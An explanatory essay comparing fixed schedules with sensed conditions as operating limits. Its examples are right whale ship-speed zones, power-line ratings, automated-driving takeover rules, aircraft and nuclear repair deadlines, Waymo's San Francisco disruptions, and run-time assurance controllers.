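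These numbers are too small to prove that the rule worked. If the underlying death rate had stayed the same, four or fewer of the 14 deaths would fall in the second decade by chance about 9% of the time. Deaths and serious injuries together fell from 12 to 8, and chance would produce a split at least that favourable about 25% of the time. The records are also incomplete, since researchers document only about a third of right whale deaths.

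Like the death counts, the speeds of the ships involved suggest that slowing down reduces deaths. The National Marine Fisheries Service knew the vessel's speed in nine fatal collisions in US waters since 1990, and in eight of them it was above 10 knots. In five collisions that caused lesser injuries, only one vessel was going that fast. The service considers it impossible to establish that the rule directly caused the fall in deaths, but concludes that slower speeds have helped. It judges that the voluntary temporary zones have reduced risk only minimally.

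Neither a better calendar nor a faster alert would require boats shorter than 65 feet to slow down, because the rule exempts them. These boats accounted for five of the 12 lethal strikes recorded in US waters between 2008 and the 2022 proposal, and four of the five happened inside active seasonal zones. In one of those four, in February 2021, a 54-foot fishing boat hit a mother whale and her calf off Florida at about 21 knots. The calf died, and the boat flooded and sank, as Singer, Mustain and colleagues (2023) recount in *Go Slow, Whales Below*.

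#### Where the calendar and the sightings fall short

The dates and boundaries of the seasonal zones are based on records from before 2008. After 2010, right whales began to gather south of Martha's Vineyard and Nantucket, an area the service had not previously identified as important for feeding. In 2021 it declared 67 temporary zones, 28 of them off those two islands. *It's about time*, a review of seasonal changes in the Gulf of Maine, also notes that right whales have appeared at unexpected times and places. A calendar limit needs regular revision when the hazard can move.

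Sightings can go out of date much faster. Some survey teams report a whale within two hours, while others wait until the end of the survey day. A travelling right whale can cover 40 nautical miles a day, or about 17 in ten hours. Most zones triggered by sightings cover about 400 square nautical miles, the area of a circle with a radius of about 11 nautical miles. A whale that keeps swimming in one direction could therefore leave the area before the zone exists. Feeding whales may stay within a few miles for days, so the 15-day zones suit them better.

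Detecting whales from the ship avoids the reporting delay but leaves little time to act. The Marine Mammal Commission cites a study which found that a large cruise ship at normal speed could not take effective action when a whale was closer than 1,000 m. At 20 knots, a ship covers that distance in about 97 seconds.

The choice between the two approaches is now a political dispute. In March 2026 NOAA gave notice that it might replace the seasonal limits with other management areas and strike-avoidance technology, a plan set out in NOAA Fisheries' *Reducing Vessel Strikes to North Atlantic Right Whales*. The American Pilots' Association welcomed the move. It had objected to NOAA's 2022 proposal to enlarge the seasonal zones and make temporary ones mandatory, saying this would endanger pilot boat crews and large ships in narrow channels. The government withdrew that proposal in late 2024, according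 to Marine Technology Reporter's *American Pilots’ Association Supports NOAA's Move to Adapt North Atlantic Right Whale* (2026).

Opponents of the new plan argue that the technology isn't ready. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Critically endangered right whale faces protections rollback* (2026) cites a 2025 NOAA Fisheries document showing that none of it was commercially available. The Marine Mammal Commission considers only crewed aerial surveys and underwater microphones mature enough to trigger temporary zones, but observers can't see whales at night and microphones miss silent ones. Infrared cameras could supplement these methods but can fail in fog. The commission expects a system based entirely on detection to be extremely costly.

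Shipping companies have their own reason to keep a fixed schedule. At a NOAA workshop in 2024, their representatives stressed that they needed clear, predictable seasonal measures to plan voyages. The comment period on the new plan closed in early June 2026. NHPR's *New England Aquarium pens letter opposing changes to vessel speed limit* (2026) reported on the plan before NOAA had made a decision.

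### Ratings for power lines

A power line heats up as it carries current, and a hot line expands and sags towards whatever is below it. Its rating is the highest current it can carry without exceeding a safe temperature. Ignoring sunshine and the heat that the line radiates, the heat from the current has to equal the heat that the air carries away:

I² · R = h · (T_c − T_a)

Here I is the current, R is the line's resistance, T_c is its highest safe temperature and T_a is the air temperature. The factor h measures how well the air cools the line, and grows with wind speed. The rating is therefore

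I_max = √(h · (T_c − T_a) / R)

A seasonal rating assumes one air temperature, T_a, and one light wind for months at a time. An ambient-adjusted rating updates T_a from a measurement or forecast but keeps the assumed wind. A dynamic rating also updates the wind and other conditions along the line.

For illustration, take a line that is safe up to 100 °C and a summer rating that assumes air at 40 °C. Cooling increases roughly with the square root of wind speed, so four times the wind doubles h. Setting the summer rating at 100 gives these values:

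| Actual conditions | Seasonal | Air-temperature-adjusted | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C, assumed wind | 100 | 112 | 112 |
| 25 °C, four times the assumed wind | 100 | 112 | 158 |
| 25 °C, half the assumed wind | 100 | 112 | 94 |
| 45 °C, assumed wind | 100 | 96 | 96 |

The seasonal rating wastes capacity on most days and is too high in a heatwave. Adjusting it for air temperature fixes both errors when the wind is as strong as the rating assumes. But in nearly still air the line can safely carry only 94, so the adjusted rating of 112 overloads it by more than the seasonal rating would. The seasonal rating's pessimistic summer temperature had accidentally provided a margin for calm air. Engineers who replace one assumed value with a measurement should check whether its margin was also compensating for errors in another.

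#### Order 881

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between US states, required hourly temperature adjustment in *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), known as Order 881. According to FERC (2023), transmission providers must use air-temperature-adjusted ratings for near-term requests to send power and seasonal ratings for longer-term ones. Regional grid operators must also have systems that let line owners update ratings electronically at least hourly. The order doesn't require dynamic ratings. FERC has asked for views on requiring them and received mixed advice on how quickly to move, according to RTO Insider's *ambient-adjusted ratings (AARs)*.

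The split between near-term and longer-term service follows from what people can forecast. Nobody can predict the temperature on a particular afternoon eight months away, so the calendar is the best information available when selling capacity that far ahead. For tomorrow afternoon, a weather forecast is much better than the calendar.

On 4 March 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, switched to transmission line ratings adjusted for air temperature. T&D World's *PJM Implements Ambient-Air Adjusted Transmission Line Ratings Under FERC Order 881* describes a system that updates ratings hourly from temperature forecasts for 47 regions, up to 10 days ahead. For studies up to 12 months ahead, PJM uses monthly seasonal ratings. In *FERC-881*, Le (2026) told PJM's operating committee that line owners had to submit new tables of ratings before the switch while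 keeping the old ones up to date.

Other regions are moving more slowly. Burns & McDonnell's *Smart Budgeting Can Keep Utilities Ahead of FERC 881 Compliance Curve* lists deadlines of April 2026 for New York, September 2026 for the Southwest Power Pool, and December 2026 for California and New England. MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, has until the end of 2028. Software accounts for much of the delay. According to FERC (2025), California's operator could already receive hourly ratings when it asked for more time, but it wanted to coordinate the remaining changes with two market projects.

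Sources report deadlines more often than measured gains. T&D World cites research for the US Department of Energy in which cold, windy weather raised a line's usable capacity by 10% to 40%. PJM's new ratings leave out wind, so the gain from adjusting for temperature alone should be smaller. PJM had also adjusted ratings for temperature and switched between day and night ratings for years, so it gained less from the March 2026 change than it would have by moving from purely seasonal ratings.

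MISO's independent market monitor estimated that unnecessarily strict ratings cost customers an extra half a billion dollars over 2023 and 2024, a figure FERC noted when it considered MISO's request for a delay. The estimate covers the lack of both temperature-adjusted and emergency ratings, so temperature adjustment alone would have saved only part of that amount.

Air temperature is close to ideal for sensing on the five questions. It varies widely within a season, thermometers work in hot weather, and forecasts give days of warning. Whales are much harder to detect, and a whale that goes undetected can die. It is therefore reasonable that regulators are moving towards sensed limits for power lines, while the Marine Mammal Commission wants to keep the seasonal zones for ships.

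### A schedule outside and sensing inside

The usual solution is to combine the two. A schedule sets the hours or season in which a system may operate, and sensors can stop or slow it during that time. The shuttle with a morning ban and a fog detector works this way.

Canada's whale measures have a similar structure. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Canada continues strong protections for endangered North Atlantic right whales* (2026) describes a mandatory seasonal 10-knot limit over more than 65,000 km² of the Gulf of St Lawrence, and slowdowns in the main shipping lanes when someone detects a whale. The fixed limit covers the waters where whales are most likely to be, while ships in the lanes can travel faster until a whale is detected.

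The National Marine Fisheries Service used the same reasoning in its withdrawn 2022 proposal. Fixed dates suit the calving grounds off the southeastern coast, where whales arrive every winter and traffic is heavy. In the central Gulf of Maine, whales appear in most but not all autumns and winters, and fewer fast ships pass through, so the service preferred to wait for a detection. Of the 67 temporary zones it declared in 2021, 54 would have fallen within its redrawn seasonal zones, so an up-to-date schedule would have left only 13 to the detection system.

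A combined limit also needs a rule for when monitoring is inadequate. If bad weather grounds the survey aircraft, a lack of sightings doesn't mean there are no whales. The Marine Mammal Commission suggests setting a minimum level of monitoring for each area, with a speed limit that takes effect whenever monitoring falls below it. Canada did something similar in June 2019. According to Transport Canada, it put a blanket 10-knot limit on parts of two shipping lanes after several whales died, then returned to limits triggered by detections after flights in July found no whales there.

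One objection to combining the limits is that the operator has the drawbacks of both. The shuttle company has to buy and maintain a fog detector, yet its vehicles still stand idle on clear mornings, so it loses 267 hours instead of 48. The rules also become harder to follow. Canada's 2026 map of the Gulf contains fixed zones, triggered zones, seasonal areas, a voluntary zone and a restricted area (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *2026 Transport Canada restricted area activated to protect North Atlantic right whales*, 2026).

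The objection is convincing if the detector has a sensitivity of 95%, but a new operator may not know whether it does. If the true figure is 60%, the detector alone leaves 16 foggy hours of operation, and adding the ban cuts them to 4. If the detector fails completely, the ban cuts them from 40 to 10. The ban therefore protects against a bad estimate of the detector's sensitivity, but the lost mornings become harder to justify as evidence about the detector builds up.

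The operator can keep some of the schedule's benefit without the ban by making the detector more cautious in the morning. When the detector reports clear air, it is wrong about 0.7% of the time in the morning window and 0.07% of the time later in the day, because fog is more common in the morning. Suppose a stricter morning threshold raises sensitivity to 99% and the false alarm rate to 10%. The shuttle would then lose about 52 hours of service in the morning and 17 later, or 69 in all, and would run in fog for 0.8 hours. Compared with the full ban combined with the detector, it would provide 198 more hours of service and run in fog for 18 more minutes.

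## Deciding what happens when a limit is reached

The main practical difference between the two kinds of limit is that a planner can arrange a scheduled end in advance, while a sensed condition can end operation at any point in a trip. A shuttle whose service ends at 10 p.m. can refuse any booking that would run past ten, so it should rarely be mid-trip when the limit is reached. But if fog crosses the trigger threshold at 9:40, the shuttle may be halfway over a bridge with four passengers aboard. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what the vehicle will do, wherever it is at the time.

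### The possible responses

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | Going on is worse than standing still, as at the edge of floodwater | The vehicle blocks a lane, a junction or a railway crossing |
| Slow down | The risk depends on speed, as in rain | The trip takes longer, so exposure lasts longer |
| Leave the area | The hazard is local, or the city has issued an emergency geofence order | The way out is jammed |
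| Hand over to a person | Somebody qualified is aboard or on a remote link | The person is slow, busy or out of contact |
| Finish the trip | Little of the trip remains and the risk grows slowly | A jam turns a short trip into a long one |
| Continue for a fixed time | A backup still works after a partial failure | The backup fails before the time is up |

The best response depends on where the system is as well as on the hazard. In fog, a shuttle on a bridge should probably slow down and drive off the bridge before it parks, but if it is beside an empty lay-by, it should pull in. A software agent can also reach a limit at a bad time to stop. If it has shut down ten servers and reaches its scheduled stopping time before restarting them, stopping at once leaves all ten off. It should finish the batch or undo it, and it shouldn't start a batch that it can't finish in time.

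Slowing down looks like the mildest response, but it takes time to work. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, studied a car that follows another on a motorway when rain sets in. The gap that was safe on a dry road is suddenly too short. For illustration, suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car behind reacts in 0.5 s, and the car in front can brake at 6 m/s². If the rear car can brake at 5 m/s² on the dry road, it needs a gap of

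25 × 0.5 + 25²/(2 × 5) − 25²/(2 × 6) = 22.9 m

If rain cuts the rear car's braking to 4 m/s² while the car in front, which has better tyres, can still brake at 6 m/s², the gap has to grow from 22.9 m to 38.5 m. The rear car can open the extra 15.6 m in about 8 seconds by driving 2 m/s slower than the car in front, or in a little less time because the required gap shrinks as it slows.

During those seconds the car is breaking its own safety rule. Fraunhofer proposes two checks to decide whether it may carry on. The first is whether its brakes could still prevent a collision if the car in front braked hard, and the second is how long it will take to be safe again. If either value falls outside its threshold, the car makes a minimal risk manoeuvre.

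### How much warning a safe stop needs

Suppose a driverless truck must not drive in heavy rain, and that it can stop safely only at lay-bys and service areas. The warning it needs, W, is

W = t_c + D/v

where t_c is the time for confirming the information and deciding, D is the distance to the next safe stop and v is the truck's speed. At 90 km/h with 20 km to go, D/v alone is 20/90 of an hour, or 13 minutes 20 seconds.

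An on-board rain sensor detects rain only when drops land on it, so it gives no advance warning. The truck would then have to drive for 13 minutes in conditions that the limit forbids, or stop on the hard shoulder beside fast traffic. Even a sensor that could detect rain 250 m ahead would give only 10 seconds' warning. The truck needs a forecast, or at least a weather-radar picture of the road ahead.

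If the radar picture is up to 5 minutes old and the decision takes another minute, W is a little over 19 minutes, which we can round up to 20. A rain band moving at 40 km/h covers about 13 km in that time. Before the truck passes a lay-by, its dispatcher therefore has to check whether heavy rain is present or might form within 13 km of any part of the next 20 km of road. The decision is harder after the lay-by, because a truck that is a kilometre past it has to drive the next 19 km unless it can turn round.

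Extra stopping places help here, as they did for the bus in fog. With one every 5 km, the driving time falls to 3 minutes 20 seconds. Alternatively, the developer can show that the truck drives safely in heavy rain at a lower speed. At 50 km/h, the truck would take 24 minutes to cover the 20 km but would stay within its limits, so a late forecast would delay it without making it less safe.

Aviation rules directly limit the distance to a safe landing, since an airliner can't stop in flight. Under US airline rules, a two-engine airliner must stay within an hour's flight, at its one-engine speed, of an adequate airport, unless the airline has approval for longer diversions. The limit applies on every flight, including the great majority in which neither engine fails, because engines fail with little or no warning.

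### Conditions that start a clock

A limit can also combine the two kinds. A sensed event starts a clock, and the system may continue until the time runs out. This gives people time to respond or repair something, and limits how long the risk lasts if they don't.

#### Ten seconds for the driver

*UN Regulation No. 157*, in force since 2021, sets the conditions for approving cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver watching the road. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the maximum to 130 km/h. When the car is about to leave its permitted conditions, it issues a "transition demand", asking the driver to take over. It must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded 10 seconds after the demand started, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². It may start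 the manoeuvre immediately if the car or the system has a severe failure.

The regulation distinguishes planned events from unplanned ones. For a planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit where the permitted road ends, the demand for the driver to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before that point, even if the driver never reacts.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Latest point for the demand |
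|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m before the event |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m before the event |

When the car detects an unplanned event, such as bad weather or roadworks, it demands that the driver take over, and it has to keep driving during the handover. In ten seconds at 130 km/h, it may travel another 361 m into the rain that triggered the demand, though it can slow down. A manufacturer therefore has to set the limit so that the system can keep working for at least ten seconds beyond it.

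The driver needs the time because the regulation permits other activities, such as watching a film on the car's own screen. The car must switch the film off when it issues the demand. Ten seconds is enough for most people but not all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to take back control when nothing was urgent, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop by itself because the slowest drivers would respond too late. A longer period would help them, but it would also leave the car in unsuitable conditions for longer whenever the event was unplanned.

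#### Days to repair an aircraft

Airliners often fly with something broken. A minimum equipment list names the items that may be out of order at departure and the conditions that then apply. In the United States, each item on the list has a repair category:

- Category A: the period that the list states for that item.
- Category B: 3 calendar days.
- Category C: 10 calendar days.
- Category D: 120 calendar days.

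The count excludes the day the crew records the fault. If a pilot reports a category B item at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until midnight at the end of 29 January to repair it.

The regulator must first accept that the aircraft is safe without the item, usually because a second unit does the same job or the crew can work around the loss. The repair interval limits how long the aircraft relies on that backup or workaround, but gives it time to reach a base with the parts and mechanics. Category D is for equipment the aircraft doesn't need for safe flight.

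If the backup fails on average once in 10,000 flight hours, an aircraft that flies 12 hours a day has about a 1.2% chance of losing the backup as well during the ten days (120 flight hours) of category C, and about a 0.36% chance during the three days of category B. An aircraft that flies 2 hours a day has a sixth of that exposure but gets the same number of days. Calendar days are therefore a rough proxy for flight hours, but anyone with the logbook can check them.

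Some equipment faults limit the weather an aircraft may fly in. If the weather radar is broken, a US airline may not send the aircraft on an instrument flight where it can reasonably expect thunderstorms. If the radar fails in the air, the crew instead follows a procedure from the operations manual, because the aircraft has already departed. Autonomous vehicles could also have different rules for faults found before a trip and faults that occur during one. A robotaxi with one faulty camera might finish its trip by a cautious route but accept no new passenger until a mechanic has replaced the camera.

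#### Hours to repair a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, calls the corresponding period a completion time. Its *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants give these times for restoring the power supplies that safety equipment depends on, for a plant with two lines from the grid and two emergency diesel generators.

| Out of service | Completion time |
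|---|---|
| One grid line | 72 hours |
| One diesel generator | 72 hours |
| Both grid lines | 24 hours |
| One grid line and one diesel generator | 12 hours |
| Both diesel generators | 2 hours |

If the staff miss the deadline, they must bring the reactor to hot standby within 6 hours of the deadline and to cold shutdown within 36 hours of it. For example, a diesel generator that fails at 8 a.m. on Monday must work again by 8 a.m. on Thursday. Otherwise, the reactor must be in hot standby by 2 p.m. on Thursday and in cold shutdown by 8 p.m. on Friday.

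The NRC bases the 72 hours on the capacity of the remaining supplies, a reasonable time for repairs and the low probability of an accident in the meantime. The two-hour limit applies when both diesels are out and the grid is the plant's only source of alternating current. A large reactor that suddenly stops feeding the grid can destabilise it, and the plant would then lose that supply too. The NRC therefore judged that running for a very short time could be less risky than shutting down at once.

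Fixed completion times treat every case alike, whatever else is out of order. Many plants can now calculate a risk-informed time instead, under industry guidance (NEI 06-09) that the NRC accepted in 2007. The plant's risk model estimates how much the failure raises the yearly frequency of core damage, ΔCDF, and the permitted time is

T = 10⁻⁵ / ΔCDF, up to a maximum of 30 days

so each outage may add at most a one in 100,000 chance of core damage. A second budget, ten times smaller, covers a large early release of radioactivity.

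If a failed pump adds one in a million to the risk each day, the plant has 10 days. Suppose a second component fails after 4 days and doubles the added risk. The plant has used 4 of its 10 millionths, and the other 6 will last only 3 days, so the deadline moves from day 10 to day 7. For a fault that adds one in ten million per day, the formula would allow 100 days, but the maximum cuts that to 30. The maximum protects against possible errors or omissions in the risk model.

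This method is much fairer than a fixed period, but it needs a tested risk model of the entire plant. To use a similar method, robotaxi companies would have to know how much each fault adds to the risk of a crash. Until they do, a short fixed period is easier to defend.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited at the junction for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

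Waymo (2026) gave state regulators at the CPUC a timeline of the day its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The first signals failed at about noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stayed at their junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car on average, that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage, in which a car can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready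 for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.

But even a few dozen badly placed cars can do harm. SFCTA reports that at least three directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m., nine minutes before Waymo suspended service, the mayor texted its chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. KQED found that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders.

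Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, said the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention a network failure. The remedy depends on the cause, since extra remote staff would shorten a queue but couldn't help cars that had lost their connection. Waymo's explanation fits the timeline better, because the cars coped for five hours before the requests surged, but some cars may well have lost their connection too.

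A small excess of requests can make this kind of queue grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 dark-signal requests a minute but receive 30. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 10 minutes for an answer. A car stopped at a junction for 10 minutes also slows the traffic around it, which can cause other cars to request help.

A limit on the number of dark signals would have ended Waymo's service around lunchtime, hours before the cars had difficulties. A limit on the number of unanswered requests would have taken effect soon after 5 p.m., when far fewer cars were stuck than later. Waymo has since set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in such requests, which is similar to the second limit. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. That shortens the queue, but the cars then cross more dark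 junctions without a human check, so the result depends on how well they handle those junctions on their own.

### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

Unlike the power cut, the city's Fourth of July fireworks were announced in advance. Waymo coordinated with officials beforehand, but its cars still obstructed traffic, as the mayor complained in a letter summarised in SFCTA's *Executive Director's Report* (2026). For the country's 250th anniversary, the display was on the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the bay side of the city. In the opinion piece *Lack of Good Transit is the Real Culprit*, Kucera (2026) puts the crowd at more than 100,000 in neighbourhoods with no rail service.

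Nobody has published a firm count of the stalled robotaxis. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens in the Presidio, the parkland next to the bridge. One witness counted about 20, and Waymo acknowledged "several". The company confirmed the reports of flat batteries but didn't say how many cars were affected, according to Barmann's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026).

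The effect of a stalled car depended on what the cars behind it did. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that other Waymos lined up behind a disabled one at Lake and Arguello streets instead of driving round it. Waiting was cautious for each robotaxi, but together they blocked a lane. Human drivers queued behind them far back into the Presidio until they realised the line wasn't moving and overtook it car by car.

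The robotaxis didn't cause the whole jam. At 9 p.m., about when the show began, 66% of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less, Barmann reports. The figure comes from a letter in which Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo, but it also shows that the roads were clogged before the crowd started for home. The president of the city's Board of Supervisors called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". The city's transport agency took some responsibility, and Waymo pointed to unplanned road closures in a statement quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*.

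Waymo's cars were struggling with the crowds and traffic even before the fireworks started, according to the mayor's letter, as reported by KQED. The company could have used this as a trigger to stop sending cars into the area and start withdrawing those inside. By the end of the show, withdrawing them was no longer possible because the exits were jammed and the tow trucks were stuck in the same traffic. Congestion rules out most responses as it grows, so a limit on congestion has to take effect early to be of much use.

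The flat batteries suggest that the reserve was adequate for the drive back but not for a long wait. A car that keeps 10 kWh for the drive to its depot may have plenty of energy for 30 km. But if its computers, sensors and cooling draw 2.5 kW, that reserve will run out after four hours in a stationary queue. For a crowded event, the battery threshold should cover the longest plausible wait as well as the trip home.

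### When a whole fleet stops together

Engineers usually assess a minimal risk condition for one vehicle. A single car stopped at the kerb with its hazard lights on is a small nuisance. If 800 cars each stop for 5 minutes once in every 24 hours of driving, at unrelated times, on average fewer than three are stopped at any moment. But a shared cause such as a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update can stop hundreds at once, which an assessment of one car does not account for.

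A shared cause can also stop more cars at once than remote workers can help. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that it had about 70 remote workers for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, KQED reports. That can be plenty when cars need help at random. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 San Francisco that if 100 cars get stuck at once, there aren't enough people to free them all at the same time. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). More staff would help with a moderate surge, though no company is likely to keep one worker per car in reserve.

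A fleet therefore needs its own warning time. For N cars returning to a depot that can admit c cars a minute, a cautious estimate is

W = t_c + t_trip + N/c

where t_trip is the time for the longest trip still under way and the drive back. With 5 minutes to decide, 50 minutes of driving, 800 cars and a depot that admits 10 a minute, W is 135 minutes. Most of that is the queue at the gate, which would itself block streets if every car set off at once. In December the depots were part of the problem, because Waymo's own facilities had lost power and it had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m.

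The dangerous period is shorter if the cars park first and return to the depot later. If they can wait in legal spaces near where their trips end, they're out of traffic within about 40 minutes, and the depot can then call them in at a rate it can handle. Waymo did this in December, when it told its cars to pull over and brought them back in waves. This only works while the cars can reach free spaces, so the company has to choose the spaces beforehand, away from fire stations, junctions and tram tracks.

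Transit officials in San Diego objected when Waymo applied to expand there, citing the December power cut and warning that stopped cars could block trolley lines. CPUC staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because the state's vehicle regulator is responsible for the safety of vehicles on the road. But they had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during a major disruption, and Waymo described incident teams, changes to operations and messages to passengers. Staff approved the expansion on 14 August 2026, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

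An operator can also respond in stages, starting with steps that are easy to reverse. For example, when requests for help reach twice their normal rate, it could stop accepting bookings in the affected district. At three times the rate, it could route cars around the district and park the empty ones, and at four times it could end the remaining trips at the nearest safe kerb. A false alarm at the first stage would lose the operator a few fares. If the emergency is real, fewer cars will be on the road, and those that remain will be more likely to get an answer when they request help.

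## Building limits into machines, fleets and software agents

If an operator plans to stop taking bookings when requests for help double, it needs software that refuses the next booking. Engineers can build such a check into the machine, into the dispatch system that assigns work to a fleet, or into the permissions of the software that issues commands. A check inside the machine reacts fastest and works without a radio link. A dispatch system reacts more slowly but has information about the other vehicles and the hours ahead. Permissions matter most for software agents, which act through other people's equipment.

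### A backup controller inside the machine

The software that drives a car or flies a drone is usually too complex to verify completely. Run-time assurance surrounds it with simpler parts that engineers can verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has four parts:

- a complex controller that does the normal work;
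- a backup controller that does little more than keep the system safe;
- a monitor that compares the system's state with a boundary;
- a switch that gives control to the backup when the monitor requires it.

One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose flight computers carry a second set of control laws based on those of the older 747. ASTM International's standard F3269 applies the same arrangement to aircraft. A developer can then focus verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup, because the aircraft depends on them whenever the complex controller goes wrong.

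The switch has to act while the backup can still succeed. Take a survey drone that must stay inside a geofence and whose backup simply brakes to a hover. The monitor should switch when the distance to the boundary, d, satisfies

d ≤ v·(Δ + t) + v²/(2a) + e

Here v is the drone's speed over the ground, Δ is the time between checks, t is the time the switch takes, a is the braking rate and e is the position error. At 15 m/s, with checks every 0.1 s, a switching time of 0.2 s, braking at 3 m/s² and an error of 5 m, the threshold is 4.5 + 37.5 + 5 = 47 m. If a tailwind raises the ground speed to 20 m/s, the threshold rises to 78 m. A fixed threshold of 50 m would therefore work in calm air but let the drone overshoot by up to 28 m in that wind. The formula holds only if the drone doesn't accelerate between the check and the switch.

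A time-based limit can use the same mechanism. If the drone must land by 20:00 and is 3 km from its base, it needs 200 seconds to fly back at 15 m/s, plus the time to land. When the time remaining falls to that total, the monitor switches to a backup that flies the drone home.

Multiplying the complex controller's failure rate by the monitor's underestimates the risk if both rely on the same faulty sensor. Suppose the controller steers the drone toward the boundary once in 1,000 flight hours and the monitor misses 1% of these events. If the failures are independent, the drone leaves the geofence once in 100,000 hours. But if both use one satellite receiver, which gives a badly wrong position at a critical moment once in 10,000 hours, the drone leaves about 11 times as often. Satellite receivers commonly supply the time as well as the position, so a single fault can make both the geofence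 and the landing deadline fail. A second receiver of the same model helps if the first one breaks, but radio interference can affect both. An independent source of position, such as a camera that tracks the ground, protects better against interference.

### Correcting individual commands

Simplex replaces the whole controller when the system gets close to a boundary. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an "enforcer" that instead corrects individual commands. It can suppress a command, delay it, or insert one that the controller never issued. If a cruise control tries to accelerate at the wrong moment, the enforcer can suppress that command and leave the cruise control running.

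The engineer writes the safety requirement as a hybrid automaton. This is a set of modes, such as accelerating, cruising and decelerating, with equations for how speed and distance change in each mode and conditions for entering or staying in it. Because the equations also cover the time between readings, the enforcer can calculate when the car will cross a limit and act at that moment.

Sarwar and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a car following another that travels at a steady 50 km/h. The gap had to stay above 10 m. The controller, which issued a command or a "continue" signal every second, was faulty. Without the enforcer, the gap eventually fell below 10 m. When the enforcer was active, it intervened four times.

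| Time | Gap | New command from the controller | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | 98.9 m | Accelerate | Delayed it until 1.29 s, when the gap passed 100 m |
| 5.22 s | 100.0 m | None | Inserted a command to hold the speed |
| 9.00 s | 79.2 m | Accelerate | Suppressed it |
| 10.67 s | 70.0 m | None | Inserted a command to slow down |

In the second intervention, the enforcer acted between readings. If it had waited until the 6-second reading, the car would have gained another 2.3 m/s. When the simulation ended at 15 seconds, the gap was 55.6 m and the car was still slowing. At that rate of deceleration, the gap would have stopped shrinking at about 55 m, so the test never brought the car near the 10 m limit.

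The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds to respond to each event on a laptop processor. That is fast enough for commands issued once a second, but the slowest response matters more in a safety component, and an average doesn't put a bound on it. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors and tests on physical hardware to future work.

The method also depends on an accurate model of the car. To set the boundaries between modes, Sarwar and colleagues calculate the highest safe speed for each gap d:

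v_safe = √(v_f² + 2K·(d − S))

Here v_f is the speed of the car in front, K is the braking rate and S is the 10 m minimum gap. With K at 6 m/s², a car doing 120 km/h behind one doing 50 km/h needs a gap of about 87 m. But the worked example limits deceleration to 3 m/s², and at that rate the formula gives 163 m. An enforcer with K set too high would approve commands that leave the car too little room to brake.

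An enforcer can enforce a requirement only if, from every permitted state, at least one command leads to another permitted state. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 12 m behind a stationary lorry, every available command leads to a collision. The engineer has to prevent the car from reaching that state, for example by limiting its speed when the gap is still 80 m.

### Locks in the dispatch system

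A dispatch lock is a check in a fleet's scheduling software that blocks a trip unless the trip will stay within every limit until it ends. It can reject a booking that would run past closing time, a route through a closed street or a vehicle with a broken sensor.

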